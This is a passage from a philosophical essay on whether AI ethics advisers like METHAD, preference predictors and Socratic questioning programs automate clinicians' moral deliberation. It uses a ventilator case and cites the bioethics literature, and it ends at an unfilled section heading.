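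This is close to Makins's position, but with hospital policies to protect it. Needing those policies partly concedes that calling the program an adviser isn't enough to keep it one. Riddle argued that part of the appeal of a P4 is that it doesn't panic, but that hospitals get that benefit only if clinicians, who do panic, step back from the decision. Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a program that only assists may lose some of its benefits and still be worth having. That seems right, though no one will know how much benefit would remain until someone tests it. Surrogates seem to want to stay in charge. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) summarize the surrogates' attitude in the subtitle of *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are ...".

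Funer and Hempeler object that relying on wishes people have deliberately expressed respects autonomy more robustly than relying on even a highly accurate prediction. A woman who writes "no ventilation" in an advance directive is making a decision, and her relatives would misunderstand her if they treated it only as strong evidence of her preferences. Funer and Hempeler would therefore put more effort into digital tools that help people plan ahead. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of promoting such planning have had limited success. Ballantyne and Style suggested a compromise in which the predictor fills in a draft directive while the person is still well enough to correct it.

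The evidence model also separates predicting from judging too cleanly. Some people would refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. Schwan asks whether a P4 should predict that refusal or the choice that best fits the person's values and fundamental commitments. Earp and colleagues choose the second, which is probably the better aim. But the prediction then depends on someone's judgement about which of the patient's wishes deserve respect, for example that a religious objection to blood reflects a fundamental commitment and a fear of needles does not.

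### An adviser that uses the person's own principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a program that would go beyond predictions and recommend what people ought to do by their own moral standards. For example, a shopper who cares about animals rarely has time to find out which eggs are really free range. She would give the program her criteria, or let it infer them from her answers to questions. It would then gather the facts and rank her options by how well they met those criteria.

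All the program's advice has the implicit form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". The user can accept that conditional and still reject the advice by giving up the principle. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine that the program advises a utilitarian, who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone impartially, to give half his income to charity. He might decide that a third is enough, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and abandon it. The program works out what his principles imply, and he deliberates about whether to keep them. Giubilini and Savulescu call the aim "reflective equilibrium", a state in which a person has adjusted principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

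This works well for eggs, because the shopper already knows what she values and lacks only facts, but it works less well on the ward. The daughter may believe both that doctors should respect her father's wishes and that they should not let him suffer. If the two conflict, she has to enter how much weight she gives to each. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue from psychological research that people have no stable set of weights to enter. Their values shift with context and experience, and they are never free enough of bias to report their "true" ones. If so, the program's advice may rest on principles that the daughter no longer holds. Liu and colleagues still think she keeps the power and responsibility to decide what to do with the advice.

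Some of the principles would not be the daughter's own. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to help set basic filters, so that the program would not, for example, advise anyone to kill. They accept that killing is sometimes permissible, but they expect such cases to be very rare and think it is enough to warn users that the program can't advise on them. But in intensive care, people disagree about whether switching off a ventilator counts as killing, and the question comes up all the time. Whoever set the filter would have to settle that question before the daughter used the program.

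### When the advice already contains the weighing

METHAD's advice does not depend on the user's principles in this way, because its weights come from the training labels. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) sees an important difference between METHAD, which gives "definitive recommendations", and commercial chatbots, which often list arguments and leave users to draw their own conclusions. He also concludes that real ethical decisions are best left to humans for now. In its 2022 reply to critics, the METHAD team had likewise separated the question of whether anyone should use such decision-support systems from criticism of how it had built this one. But calling METHAD decision support only establishes who decides, not what a conscientious doctor should do with the number it gives.

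Suppose she weighs the ventilator case herself, using rough points. The chance of recovery counts 3 in favour of continuing, the pain counts 2 against, and his likely wishes count another 2 against, for a total of −1. However, she has promised the daughter to wait until a brother arrives from abroad. The promise counts 1.5 in favour, which brings the total to +0.5, so she plans to continue. Then she sees the algorithm's output of 0.36, which is mild advice to stop, so she subtracts another point, gets −0.5, and stops the ventilator.

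She has learned nothing new about the man. The program based its advice on the chance of recovery, pain and wishes she had already weighed, so she has counted each of them twice and the promise only once, because METHAD's form has no field for promises. A new survival estimate would not have caused this problem, because she would have used it to correct the 3 and redone the sum. She could avoid the double counting by replacing her own sum with 0.36, treating it as what philosophers call a pre-emptive reason, but then the program would have done that part of the weighing for her.

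The best reply for the first position is that the doctor has misused the number. If two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, they should look for the mistake, not add one total to the other. Similarly, a competent judge's verdict can be evidence about whether the doctor has correctly judged what her existing reasons support, without giving her a further reason to stop. So she should compare 0.36 with her −1, see that both favour stopping, and feel a little surer of that part of her reasoning. The promise still counts 1.5, so she continues. If the program had returned 0.8, she would have had good reason to recheck her assessment of the pain and the wishes.

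How much surer the doctor should feel depends on how reliable the program's moral verdicts are, which is harder to establish than the accuracy of a preference predictor. Researchers can test a predictor, though imperfectly, by comparing its predictions with the preferences people state about imagined scenarios while they can still answer for themselves. METHAD's 75% on new cases measures agreement with human ethicists. If the doctor were 60% confident that continuing was right and used that 75% in the earlier calculation, she would again arrive at one third. But the calculation would be valid only if the ethicists were always right and the program were equally reliable for both verdicts.

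*Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) notes that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it. It finds that the first assumption still needs examining. Someone who doubts that ethicists have moral expertise will not be much persuaded by a program that imitates them. The doctor's agreement with METHAD is also weaker evidence if she learned ethics from the same textbook cases the team used to train it.

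The reply works best for a doctor who has already weighed the case. Another doctor might have no opinion before she sees the output. If a predictor that is right 75% of the time returns "refuse", she becomes 75% confident that the man would have refused, and she still has to work out what follows from that. But if a program whose verdicts are right 75% of the time advises stopping, she becomes 75% confident that stopping is right. She has treated the output as evidence, as Makins recommends for predictions, but the program has done all the weighing behind her conclusion.

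## The view that advice takes over part of the deliberating

The second position is easy to defend in the case of the doctor who has no opinion until she reads 0.36, since the program has plainly done her weighing. But its supporters think that even a doctor who reads the output critically and is ready to reject it has given up part of the deliberating. They have four arguments, which concern the design of the program, the question the team ends up asking, the doctor's grasp of the reasons, and how her skills change over the years. All four meet the same reply, that colleagues, textbooks and ethics committees already have these effects on doctors.

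### Designers choose and weigh before the patient arrives

METHAD's designers and training cases determined which considerations count, and how much, before the man on the ventilator had his stroke. Choosing and weighing considerations are both parts of moral deliberation, so a doctor who considers only METHAD's output starts deliberating after those parts are done.

Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, describe how this could happen in medicine generally. Under the ordinary evidence model, a doctor treats an algorithm's output like a lab result and relies on her own judgement to use it ethically, which is roughly the first position. Under the ethical design model, designers build values such as fairness and privacy into the algorithm. Doctors might then stop reasoning about the ethics because they assume the designers have dealt with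 it. If so, Gundersen and Bærøe write, ethical design "might entail the outsourcing of ethical deliberations" to the designers.

For example, designers may set a program to detect a disease in its early stages. That setting also affects how many healthy people get a false alarm, and doctors may be unable to correct for it. Whether earlier treatment for some patients justifies needless tests for others is a moral question, and the doctors may not realise that the designers have already answered it.

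Such answers are especially hard to spot when nobody can inspect how a program works. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a black-box program that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The patient and the doctor can't tell whether the recommendation reflects a judgement about how much pain is tolerable, or how much a longer life is worth. A patient who would give up two months of life to avoid the side effects may never learn that the program has made the opposite choice for her.

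Gundersen and Bærøe also object that values such as transparency and accountability partly consist in people interpreting and balancing them in particular cases. If so, designers can't do the doctor's weighing in advance, even in principle. They can only replace it with something else, such as a fixed weight of −2.5 for every refusal.

Some commentaries on METHAD suggest that ease of computation influenced which moral considerations it includes. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) note that Meier and colleagues adopted the four principles partly because they could translate them into machine-readable values, but then left out justice. Rahimzadeh and colleagues think designers can't avoid justice, because the algorithm would operate in a healthcare system that is already unequal.

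Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022), in *AIgorithmic Ethics*, call METHAD a classic example of "technical sweetness", the appeal of a problem that engineers know how to solve, whether or not anyone needs the solution. They complain that the team never explained why an AI tool was the right way to help people make ethical decisions. This seems a little harsh, since the team did suggest uses, such as training medical students, though that isn't the same as finding out what doctors struggle with and what would help. If Sauerbrei and colleagues are right, the designers also decided, without much thought, which part of deliberation needed help.

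Gundersen and Bærøe propose involving doctors in the design. In their collaborative model, doctors and bioethicists tell designers which decisions require the patient's own trade-offs and how many false alarms are acceptable. Designers help doctors interpret the outputs, and doctors report back on how the program affects their work. This should produce better programs, but it returns the deliberation only to the doctors who took part. Four specialists helped choose BAIT's factors, but a doctor who later used it at another hospital would have had no say in them.

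A better reply is to show users the weights so that they can dispute them, as Demaree-Cotton and colleagues imagined a committee doing. The doctor still joins the deliberation late, but she can reconsider the earlier steps. Reviewing METHAD's 54 links would take some patience, and it would be impossible to review a program whose weights nobody can interpret.

### The recommendation becomes the question

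Before the doctor opens the program, the team is asking what it should do for this man. Once the screen shows 0.36, the team may ask instead whether it has good reason to depart from mild advice to stop. The team can answer this smaller question by looking for faults in one option, without thinking of any others. METHAD only scores a proposed intervention, so its output can't include the option of continuing for three days with better pain relief until the brother arrives. A team that rejects the advice and continues as before may never have considered that option.

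Rahimzadeh and colleagues mention anchoring as a psychological reason to expect something like this. Anchoring is the tendency to base later decisions on the first piece of evidence one receives, however weak, and they cite some evidence that it can apply to algorithms. A hospital rule could also change the question, for example by requiring doctors to write down their reasons when they depart from a recommendation but not when they follow it.

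In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, Byrnes and Robinson (2025) doubt that a recommendation changes anything if staff are free to ignore it. Their example is a real consultation about a 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, who began refusing his antiretroviral drugs while in hospital for something minor. He clearly understood his situation. Both his refusal and the thought of forcing the drugs on him distressed the nurses.

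Suppose the nurses consult a program that recommends respecting the refusal, and the hospital leaves the final decision to them. Those who already leaned that way will follow the advice and the others probably won't, so the team still has to settle its original question. If the hospital makes the recommendations binding instead, nothing protects the patient when a recommendation is wrong, perhaps because somebody mistyped a value.

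Byrnes and Robinson argue that advice is either optional and pointless or binding and dangerous. If they are right about optional advice, doctors on the ward still face the same question and the program only wastes their time. But they leave out the cases in which a doctor gives a recommendation some weight without treating it as an order, for instance by rechecking her reasoning when it differs from her own judgment. In those cases the question could change without anyone noticing, and experiments would be needed to find out how often it does.

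The best reply is that the team can form its own view before it sees the program's output, as the transplant surgeon does in the kidney method, and then use the output only as a check. A hospital can easily make this a policy, though a doctor at three in the morning might well look at the output first. Considering only whether to accept the output may also be an improvement for a tired team that would otherwise have decided on a feeling.

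### Doing the right thing without seeing why

A doctor who follows good advice does the right thing. In *An All-Too-Human Enterprise*, another commentary on METHAD, Tod Chambers asks whether it then matters what kind of intelligence worked out which principle had more weight. After all, if a computer solves a puzzling diagnosis, the patient is unlikely to mind that no human did.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral issues. Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. She may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, moral understanding is a set of abilities, including following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in similar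 cases. She argues that accepting a verdict on trust doesn't give people these abilities, which they need to justify themselves to others and to act for the reasons that make an act right.

Suppose that stopping the ventilator is right and that the doctor stops it because the program returned 0.36. When the patient's daughter asks why, the doctor can only mention the program. The following week, the doctor has another patient in much the same condition who left written instructions, and she can't say what difference those instructions make until she has filled in the program's form again.

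Byrnes and Robinson make a similar point about the 17-year-old. In the real case, an ethicist explained to the nurses that forcing a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient is sometimes justified. This patient, however, would have needed forced medication twice a day indefinitely, and would have benefited in the long term only if he cooperated. The nurses could then see how his case differed from others and explain this to his family. A program might have given the same verdict, and perhaps the weights behind it. But Byrnes and Robinson compare saying that autonomy outweighed health in this case to explaining that a football team won because it scored more points.

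They don't think adding a chatbot to supply the reasons would help. They compare it to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean so that he can fit in a round of golf, then searches Google for reasons that other doctors give. Those reasons don't explain his recommendation. But the nurses need to understand why an act is right, not why a program recommended it. If a nurse reads in a chatbot's answer that the medication would have to be forced twice a day, and sees why that matters, she has gained some moral understanding, wherever the reason came from. The argument from understanding is therefore much stronger against a verdict without reasons than against advice that comes with good ones.

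In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath asks why moral deference strikes people as odd. One difference from ordinary deference is that people can check a weather forecaster's record by looking out of the window, but have no similarly independent way to check who is reliable about right and wrong. METHAD has this problem too, because someone would need to check the ethicists whose verdicts it is supposed to match.

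Defenders of deference reply that it is often the responsible choice. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch considers people who could lower their risk of wronging others by deferring to a more reliable judge. If they insist on working things out for themselves, he argues, they put their own moral achievement ahead of the people they might harm. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people often ask their friends for moral advice and that doing so usually seems sensible.

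Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, add that people who are too involved or too biased to trust their own judgement should seek advice, and that failing to do so may be a moral fault. But they define a moral expert as someone who can explain the reasons behind different courses of action rather than simply tell people what to do, so a program that returned only a number, such as 0.36, would not qualify.

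Enoch accepts that the doctor has handed the weighing over to the program but denies that this is bad. His reply seems the best, because the man on the ventilator presumably cares more about getting the right treatment than about his doctor's moral understanding. But it works only if the program is more reliable than the doctor, which McGrath's problem makes hard to establish.

The man might also want more than the right answer. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that people facing life-altering decisions deserve to have them made by someone who appreciates what is at stake for them, even if an AI would reach the same conclusion. Her argument concerns decisions that people outsource to AI, so it applies to a doctor who follows the number without weighing the case, but not to one who treats the number as advice.

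### Moral skills that go unused

Shannon Vallor's argument concerns what happens over many years, whereas the others could apply to a single use of a program. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she compares moral skills with the craft skills that workers lost when machines took over their tasks. People acquire moral skills by repeatedly dealing with moral situations, and they can't become practically wise without those skills. A technology that takes away this practice could therefore leave people worse at moral judgment. Vallor thinks this outcome is not inevitable, because people could also use technology to strengthen moral skills.

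Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman have a similar worry about AI and phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) describes a clinician's phronesis as insight into what is good for a particular patient. Gundersen and Bærøe applied the point to METHAD in their commentary, *Ethical Algorithmic Advice* (2022). Benzinger and colleagues took the worry about lost ethical sensitivity from that commentary.

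A loss of that kind would also undermine the first position, which relies on doctors to notice bad advice. METHAD's makers caught its early mistakes about refusals because they already knew how to think about refusals. A doctor who had used such a program since her first year on the wards might not have noticed them.

In *Against Moral Deference* (2026), published in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Yang replies to Eisikovits and Feldman. Yang argues that even very advanced artificial moral agents would lack the moral perception that responsibility requires. Since people can't shift responsibility onto these agents, they have a decisive incentive to keep final moral authority. The machines could then do the taxing lower-order work while people concentrated on higher-order reasoning, and people could learn from each disagreement with the machines.

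The incentive may be weaker than Yang suggests. Drivers are still responsible when they follow a route planner the wrong way down a one-way street, yet some do it anyway. A doctor also learns little from disagreeing with an output of 0.36 unless she can find out how it was produced. Much depends, too, on which tasks count as lower-order. Collecting test results surely does, but if weighing a patient's wishes against his pain is higher-order, METHAD automates the wrong part of the deliberation.

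A stronger reply is that advice can't take away practice that doctors weren't getting. Byrnes and Robinson expect these programs to appeal especially to managers of rural or underfunded hospitals, which struggle to pay for trained ethicists. If the doctor on duty would have relied on a feeling, she loses no practice by using the program, and filling in the form might teach her what to look for. But hospital staff who regularly argue about hard cases have more practice to lose. Whether doctors' skills decline is an empirical question.

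### Colleagues, textbooks and committees

Human advice raises all four concerns too. Beauchamp and Childress chose their four principles decades before METHAD's designers adopted them. When a senior doctor says she would stop, the rest of the team starts looking for reasons to disagree with her. Junior doctors defer to ethics committees, and staff who can always call a committee presumably get less practice than those who can't. Hardly anyone wants to remove colleagues and textbooks from hospitals, so it seems inconsistent to object to a program for having the same effects.

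This parity reply is a good answer to the claim that machine advice is wrong as such, but it doesn't show that advice leaves all the deliberation to the doctor. If she adopts a committee's verdict without weighing the case herself, the committee has done the weighing, and the same is true of a program that replaces the committee. Doctors have always left some of their moral deliberation to others, so whether it matters that a machine now does some of it depends on how the machine differs from their other advisers.

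Byrnes and Robinson themselves consider the parity reply that doctors are also free to ignore human ethicists, but they see two differences between an ethicist and an algorithm. First, an ethicist offers reasons that the doctor is under some pressure to answer, and the ethicist can then respond. Second, the doctor can tell the ethicist things that the form has no room for, such as her promise to wait for the brother. By the end, the two may reach a decision that both regard as shared.

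This account poses a problem for the argument about the changed question. If Byrnes and Robinson are right, doctors are under more pressure to justify departing from a human adviser's advice than from a program's. A chatbot falls in between, because the doctor can tell it about the promise and argue with its reasons. Textbooks are the least able to answer questions, but they also contain no verdict on the man on the ventilator.

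A machine's output can also seem more objective than it is. Susienka points out that people choose and label the training data and set the cut-offs, but that users are too removed from these people to see what they did. In her example, the designers of a program that assesses borrowers for a bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about accuracy, and so accept that it will turn away some people who would have repaid.

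A rejected applicant who sees only a score can't tell that anyone made that choice, and someone who sees only METHAD's 0.36 learns nothing about the people who labelled its cases. But a nurse who has worked with a surgeon for ten years may know that he nearly always wants to operate, and she can allow for it. Designers could reduce this difference by showing, next to the score, how often the program disagrees with ethicists.

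A committee with odd views about refusals affects one hospital, but if METHAD had gone into use before its makers corrected the early outputs, every hospital that used it would have received the same biased advice. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest consulting more than one moral expert when experts disagree, as people do with doctors and lawyers. That works less well if everyone uses the same program, because they all get their advice from one source.

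Uniform advice also has advantages. Rahimzadeh and colleagues work on the Data Use Oversight System, software that helps committees decide which researchers may use genomic data. Researchers apply on a standard form, and the committee checks their plans against machine-readable terms drawn from the participants' consent. Each applicant gets an equivalent review and can predict and appeal a refusal.

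A patient's family might likewise prefer advice that doesn't depend on who is on duty. But the comparison is limited, because the data system applies terms that the participants have already accepted, whereas METHAD has to weigh conflicting considerations, often for a patient who can no longer say which matters more to him.

Véliz and colleagues acknowledge that doctors relied on aspirin long before they understood how it worked. Their reply is that aspirin's mechanism is a natural fact that stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new data, and how they work depends on people. One fear that Benzinger and colleagues collected is that hospitals, insurers or companies might build in biases that favour the hospital's budget. A manager could pressure an ethics committee for the same purpose, but its members would probably notice and could object.

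None of this proves that machine advice is worse overall. Benzinger and colleagues treat human ethics support as the gold standard but add that researchers still disagree about how to measure its quality, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Most of the differences also look modest individually, because human advisers share some of them. A popular textbook may reach as many wards as a program would, but its readers reach their own verdict. A senior colleague does give a verdict, but only on her own ward and to people who can argue with her. METHAD could give verdicts in every hospital that installed it, to staff who would have nobody to argue with.

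## The view that it depends on whether the machine gives verdicts or questions

Most of the argument over METHAD assumes that an advisory program gives a verdict, but a program could ask questions instead. It could show the doctor a score of 0.36, or it could ask her why she thinks the man would refuse more treatment. Both leave the decision to her, but only the score comes with the weighing already done. People who hold the third position conclude that whether advice automates moral deliberation depends on which of these the program provides.

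### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed a program that would question people's moral reasoning without telling them what to do. They were dissatisfied with two other kinds of adviser, which they called "exhaustive" and "auxiliary". *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Voinea and colleagues, 2024) describes exhaustive advisers as producing complete moral judgements, for people to consider or for a machine to carry out, and auxiliary advisers as working from values the user supplies. Giubilini and Savulescu's program for the shopper who cares about animals is an auxiliary adviser. Lara and Deckers object that the shopper doesn't need to understand how the advice follows from her values, so she may not get much better at moral reasoning.

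The Socratic assistant would supply relevant facts, ask people to clarify their terms, point out inconsistencies, warn of biases, and suggest how to carry out a decision once they had made it. Suppose the doctor writes that the team should stop the ventilator because treatment is futile. The program might ask whether "futile" means that the man can't survive or that he would survive in a condition she thinks isn't worth living in. It might then give her the survival figures for similar patients and ask whether she would say the same about a man of 40.

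Besides these tasks, which sound morally neutral, the program would assess whether the user's judgements were ethically plausible. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) point out in *AI Moral Enhancement* that this assessment brings in moral content, though Lara and Deckers present it as neutral. If the doctor writes that the team should stop because the bed is expensive, the program can accept that reason as plausible or challenge it. Either way, its designers have taken a position on justice, which METHAD's makers avoided doing.

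### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain why questions might leave more of the thinking to people. In their example, Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices rain. He can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she turns and sees for herself. She learns the same fact either way, but when he points, her belief depends on her own eyes rather than on his reliability.

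An "authority machine" gives advice that its designers want users to take at face value. An "inspiration machine" gives people something to think about and leaves them to reach the conclusion. Landes and colleagues favour inspiration machines and think the Socratic assistant is the most promising design.

One advantage of inspiration is that its source doesn't have to be reliable. Rahij and Sonja have a running joke of telling each other that the statistics in their new paper are wrong. One day the joke makes Sonja think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A doctor could likewise learn from a program with a poor record, if she checks what it prompts her to check. This avoids much of the difficulty of establishing whether a program's moral verdicts are any good. But she won't spend time on questions that seem random, so she has to respect the program enough to consider its questions,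 but not so much that she simply obeys it.

Wording alone doesn't determine whether a machine's advice works as a verdict or a question. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is phrased as a question, but most people would hear it as an instruction. A flat statement that steak is right because it gives the most pleasure might lead a diner to examine a reason he had never put into words. Landes and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, yet they say that the Socratic assistant's conversational design avoids the risk of deference. That seems too confident, because a doctor who wants to be told what to do can treat a question as a verdict.

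They also judge advisers by whether people become morally better, in particular better motivated, rather than by whether each decision is right. That standard suits a program people use for years, but for the man on the ventilator, it matters more whether this week's decision is right.

### Help before a case and help during it

The timing of the help also matters. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, distinguish preparatory assistance, given before people consider a particular case, from on-the-spot assistance, given while they are considering it. A program can give advice at either time. It can also train people beforehand, or help with one part of the thinking during a case, such as listing options or noticing relevant features.

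In their example, Flora has been eating less meat and is visiting her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled a chicken. A program that knew Flora had regretted ignoring a cook's feelings before could remind her to think about her grandmother. If she then accepts the chicken because she appreciates the effort, she is acting on a reason of her own. If she eats it only because the program recommended it, she will be no better prepared for the next family dinner.

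Preparatory help might consist of ten invented ventilator cases that the doctor works through a month before she meets the real patient. With the real patient, she uses no program and does every step herself. Even a program that gives verdicts, such as METHAD, automates none of the deliberation about a real patient if doctors use it only in a seminar, though it may influence for years which considerations they notice.

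On-the-spot help can also be modest. O'Neill and colleagues describe a reasoning prompter, proposed by Savulescu and Maslen, that asks users whether an act would break a promise they had made to someone. That question would have reminded the doctor of her promise to wait for the brother. Savulescu and Maslen also proposed a monitor that warns people about conditions such as lack of sleep, which might be the most useful warning for a doctor working at three in the morning.

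### The ventilator case on three screens

Suppose the doctor could consult any of three programs about the man on the ventilator. The first shows only a score of 0.36. The second shows the same score and adds that the burden of treatment is certain, recovery is unlikely, and the evidence about his wishes is weak. The third shows no score and asks the doctor what he has said about living with disability, whether better pain relief is possible, and what would change her mind.

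| Step | Score | Score with reasons | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the moral question | Team | Team | Team, though the program may raise further questions |
| Describing the case | Doctor, in the form's fixed terms | Doctor, in the form's fixed terms | Doctor, in her own words, revising them as she answers |
| Choosing considerations | Designers | Designers, but the doctor sees some of what they chose | Doctor, partly prompted by the questions |
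| Weighing | Program | Program, though the stated reasons help the doctor to redo it | Doctor |
| Reaching a verdict | Program proposes one | Program proposes one | Doctor |
| Testing the verdict | Doctor, with little to go on | Doctor, by disputing the reasons | Program raises objections and the doctor answers them |
| Acting and answering for it | Team | Team | Team |

The table supports the third position on weighing, because the doctor has to do the weighing herself only if the screen shows questions. But the questions take over some of the testing. A question that brings up the 40-year-old automates a small part of deliberation for a careful doctor who would have thought of him without help, but it adds a step for a hurried doctor who would have skipped it.

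The score with reasons is the hardest to classify. The doctor might read that the evidence about the patient's wishes is weak, remember that his daughter has just found a letter, and reweigh the case. Or she might find the three reasons sensible and stop deliberating.

### Loaded questions, fluent reasons and busy doctors

Questions can be loaded individually or as a set, for instance if seven of the program's ten questions concern pain and only one concerns the daughter. O'Neill and colleagues note that designers have to present information in some order, and that the order affects reasoning. Users may not be able to tell how such choices have influenced them.

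Some of the Socratic assistant's sample questions also contain a judgement. Asking the doctor whether she is aware that two of her claims contradict each other presupposes that they do. She may have said that the team should respect the man's wishes and that it should not let him suffer. Those principles conflict in his case, but she can believe both without contradicting herself, and a program that treated them as contradictory would push her to give up something true. A bad question may be harder to resist than a bad score because it looks like help with logic.

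People can find a program's reasons convincing without understanding them. The doctor could repeat to the daughter that the burden is certain and recovery unlikely, and sound as though she had weighed the case. By Hills's standard, the doctor understands the reasons only if she can also apply them to other cases. One could check this by asking her what she would do if the pain were easy to control. If she has to consult the program again, she has memorized its reasons and deferred to its verdict. Experiments are needed to find out how often stated reasons have this effect.

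A busy doctor may not want questions at all. Landes and colleagues admit that inspiration machines go against the usual expectation that digital assistants make choices easier. The problem is greater with general chatbots, because a doctor tired of questions can type "just tell me" and turn an inspiration machine into an authority machine. A hospital could install a program that only asks questions, but she probably has another chatbot on her phone that she could use instead.

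Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes personalised advisers that reason with users, encourage them to take part in deliberation and decisions, and confront them with gaps between their stated values and their behaviour. Queloz replied in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that such advisers still involve asymmetries of power, and that people should be able to publicly contest the norms built into them. That seems right for the Socratic assistant too. If the company publishes its list of questions, a committee can object that seven of them are about pain, which is easier than reviewing 54 weights. The committee can't do this if the list is kept private.

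Scores can also prompt thought. In the kidney method, a prediction that contradicts the surgeon's first judgement works much like a good question. If judging first works as intended, which experiments would also need to test, then when the surgeon sees the prediction may matter as much as the type of output. The third position is therefore more plausible as a claim about tendencies. Doctors can skip the weighing more easily with a bare score than with questions, but neither determines whether a particular doctor does so.

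### Judgements that stay with the person

Matthieu Queloz argues more generally, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), that no adviser can finish a person's deliberation, whatever it shows on the screen. He begins by contrasting geography with ethics. If two beliefs about where Paris is conflict, at least one is false. According to value pluralists, who hold that there are several basic values and no common measure for them, two conflicting moral claims can both be true. For example, the team ought to respect the man's wishes and ought to spare him pain. Whichever it does, it may reasonably regret what it gave up.

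Queloz concludes from this that a language model can't rely on moral truths to fit together, as it can in principle rely on the consistency of geographical facts to fill gaps in its training data. Queloz also concludes that when values conflict, someone has to judge which matters more in the particular case, and argues that this judgement belongs to the person who acts. Even after a program has correctly worked out which action the relevant considerations support, she still has to ask whether she should take it. Even if she decides always to obey the program, she has to decide when and how to act. A machine's conclusion can therefore be at most advice.

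This shows that nobody can hand over the last step, but not that the person has done the earlier ones. A doctor who follows 0.36 without weighing anything also decides to act, and when. Queloz's argument is stronger where people are choosing for themselves. In his example, someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting may discover what is most important to him. It is less obvious that a doctor should be guided by what is most important to her when deciding whether another man should live. She does have to judge how far his wishes should count against his pain, but what seems to matter most is his own judgement of what is important, which he can't make.

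Queloz does think models can help by bringing up considerations people have overlooked. He describes Kaleido, a model that generates 100 values, rights and duties that might bear on a situation, filters them, and scores each for relevance. Each score is roughly a prediction of how likely another model, GPT-4, was to mention that value in such a situation, so a high score doesn't mean the value should prevail. A list like this would suit the ventilator team better without the scores.

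A natural response is to train the adviser on the user's own values. Muriel Leuenberger argues that the personal nature of deliberation counts against such personalised advisers and in favour of general ones. In a commentary, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Queloz argues that general advisers have limits too.

### Rivelli's conditions for legitimate help

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, tries to set out when a machine's help with ethical deliberation is legitimate. The proposal borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, between how people come across an idea and what justifies it. Language models may help people find options, but nothing they produce counts as a justification. Rivelli derives five conditions:

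1. Identifiable people supply the decisive moral premises and endorse the final justification.
2. The machine helps only with discovery, such as generating and drafting options.
3. Before anyone tries to justify a proposal, it takes the form of a clear, step-by-step procedure that people can check.
4. People debate it without the machine, accept, reject or amend it, and record their reasons and any dissent under their names.
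5. They monitor the results, and revise or withdraw the procedure if it doesn't work as expected.

These conditions rule out stopping the ventilator because the program returned 0.36. They allow the doctor to consider the program's stated reasons, which become reasons in the deliberation once she has assessed them, adopted them and made herself accountable for them. Rivelli thinks a language model can display an argument but only a person can assert one. Someone might object that a good argument is good whoever produced it. Rivelli can accept this about the text the program displays, because the condition concerns who takes responsibility for it.

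Rivelli thinks the most serious practical objection is that a committee asked to approve a machine's proposal may simply sign it. To prevent this, Rivelli would have the machine draft several competing proposals for the committee to compare, and would put different people in charge of drafting and approval. The committee could reject every draft, and "the model suggested it" would not be an acceptable reason. These precautions are sensible, but Rivelli offers no evidence that they work, and a tired committee could still pick the first draft and justify it afterwards.

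The conditions suit a hospital that has weeks to write a policy better than a doctor who has ten minutes. Rivelli wants people to put the checked procedures, not the language model, in control of critical processes. A procedure may use predictions as long as its thresholds are explicit. A committee could therefore use a chatbot to help draft a rule that ends ventilation when the predicted chance of survival falls below 5%, debate it properly, and adopt it. After that careful deliberation, the rule might be applied to a patient without anyone deliberating about his case. Rivelli's procedures can include points at which a case goes back to people, so much would depend on whether the committee had included one for a patient whose daughter objects.

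## What it would take to rationalise a moral decision

Supporters of moral algorithms expect them to make decisions more rational. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the benefits supporters claim, including greater efficiency and relief from the limits of human thinking. But critics say that a doctor who follows a score and then reads the program's reasons out to the family is rationalising a decision she never reasoned her way to. Byrnes and Robinson's obstetrician does the same without a program when he looks up medical reasons for a caesarean he recommended because of a golf game.

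To rationalise a moral decision can mean to make it consistent and calculable, to show the reasons for which someone made it, or to invent reasons for it afterwards. These require different things, so a program that helps with one may not help with another. People who disagree about whether a program rationalises moral decisions can therefore both be right, if they are using the word in different senses.

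### Making decisions consistent and calculable

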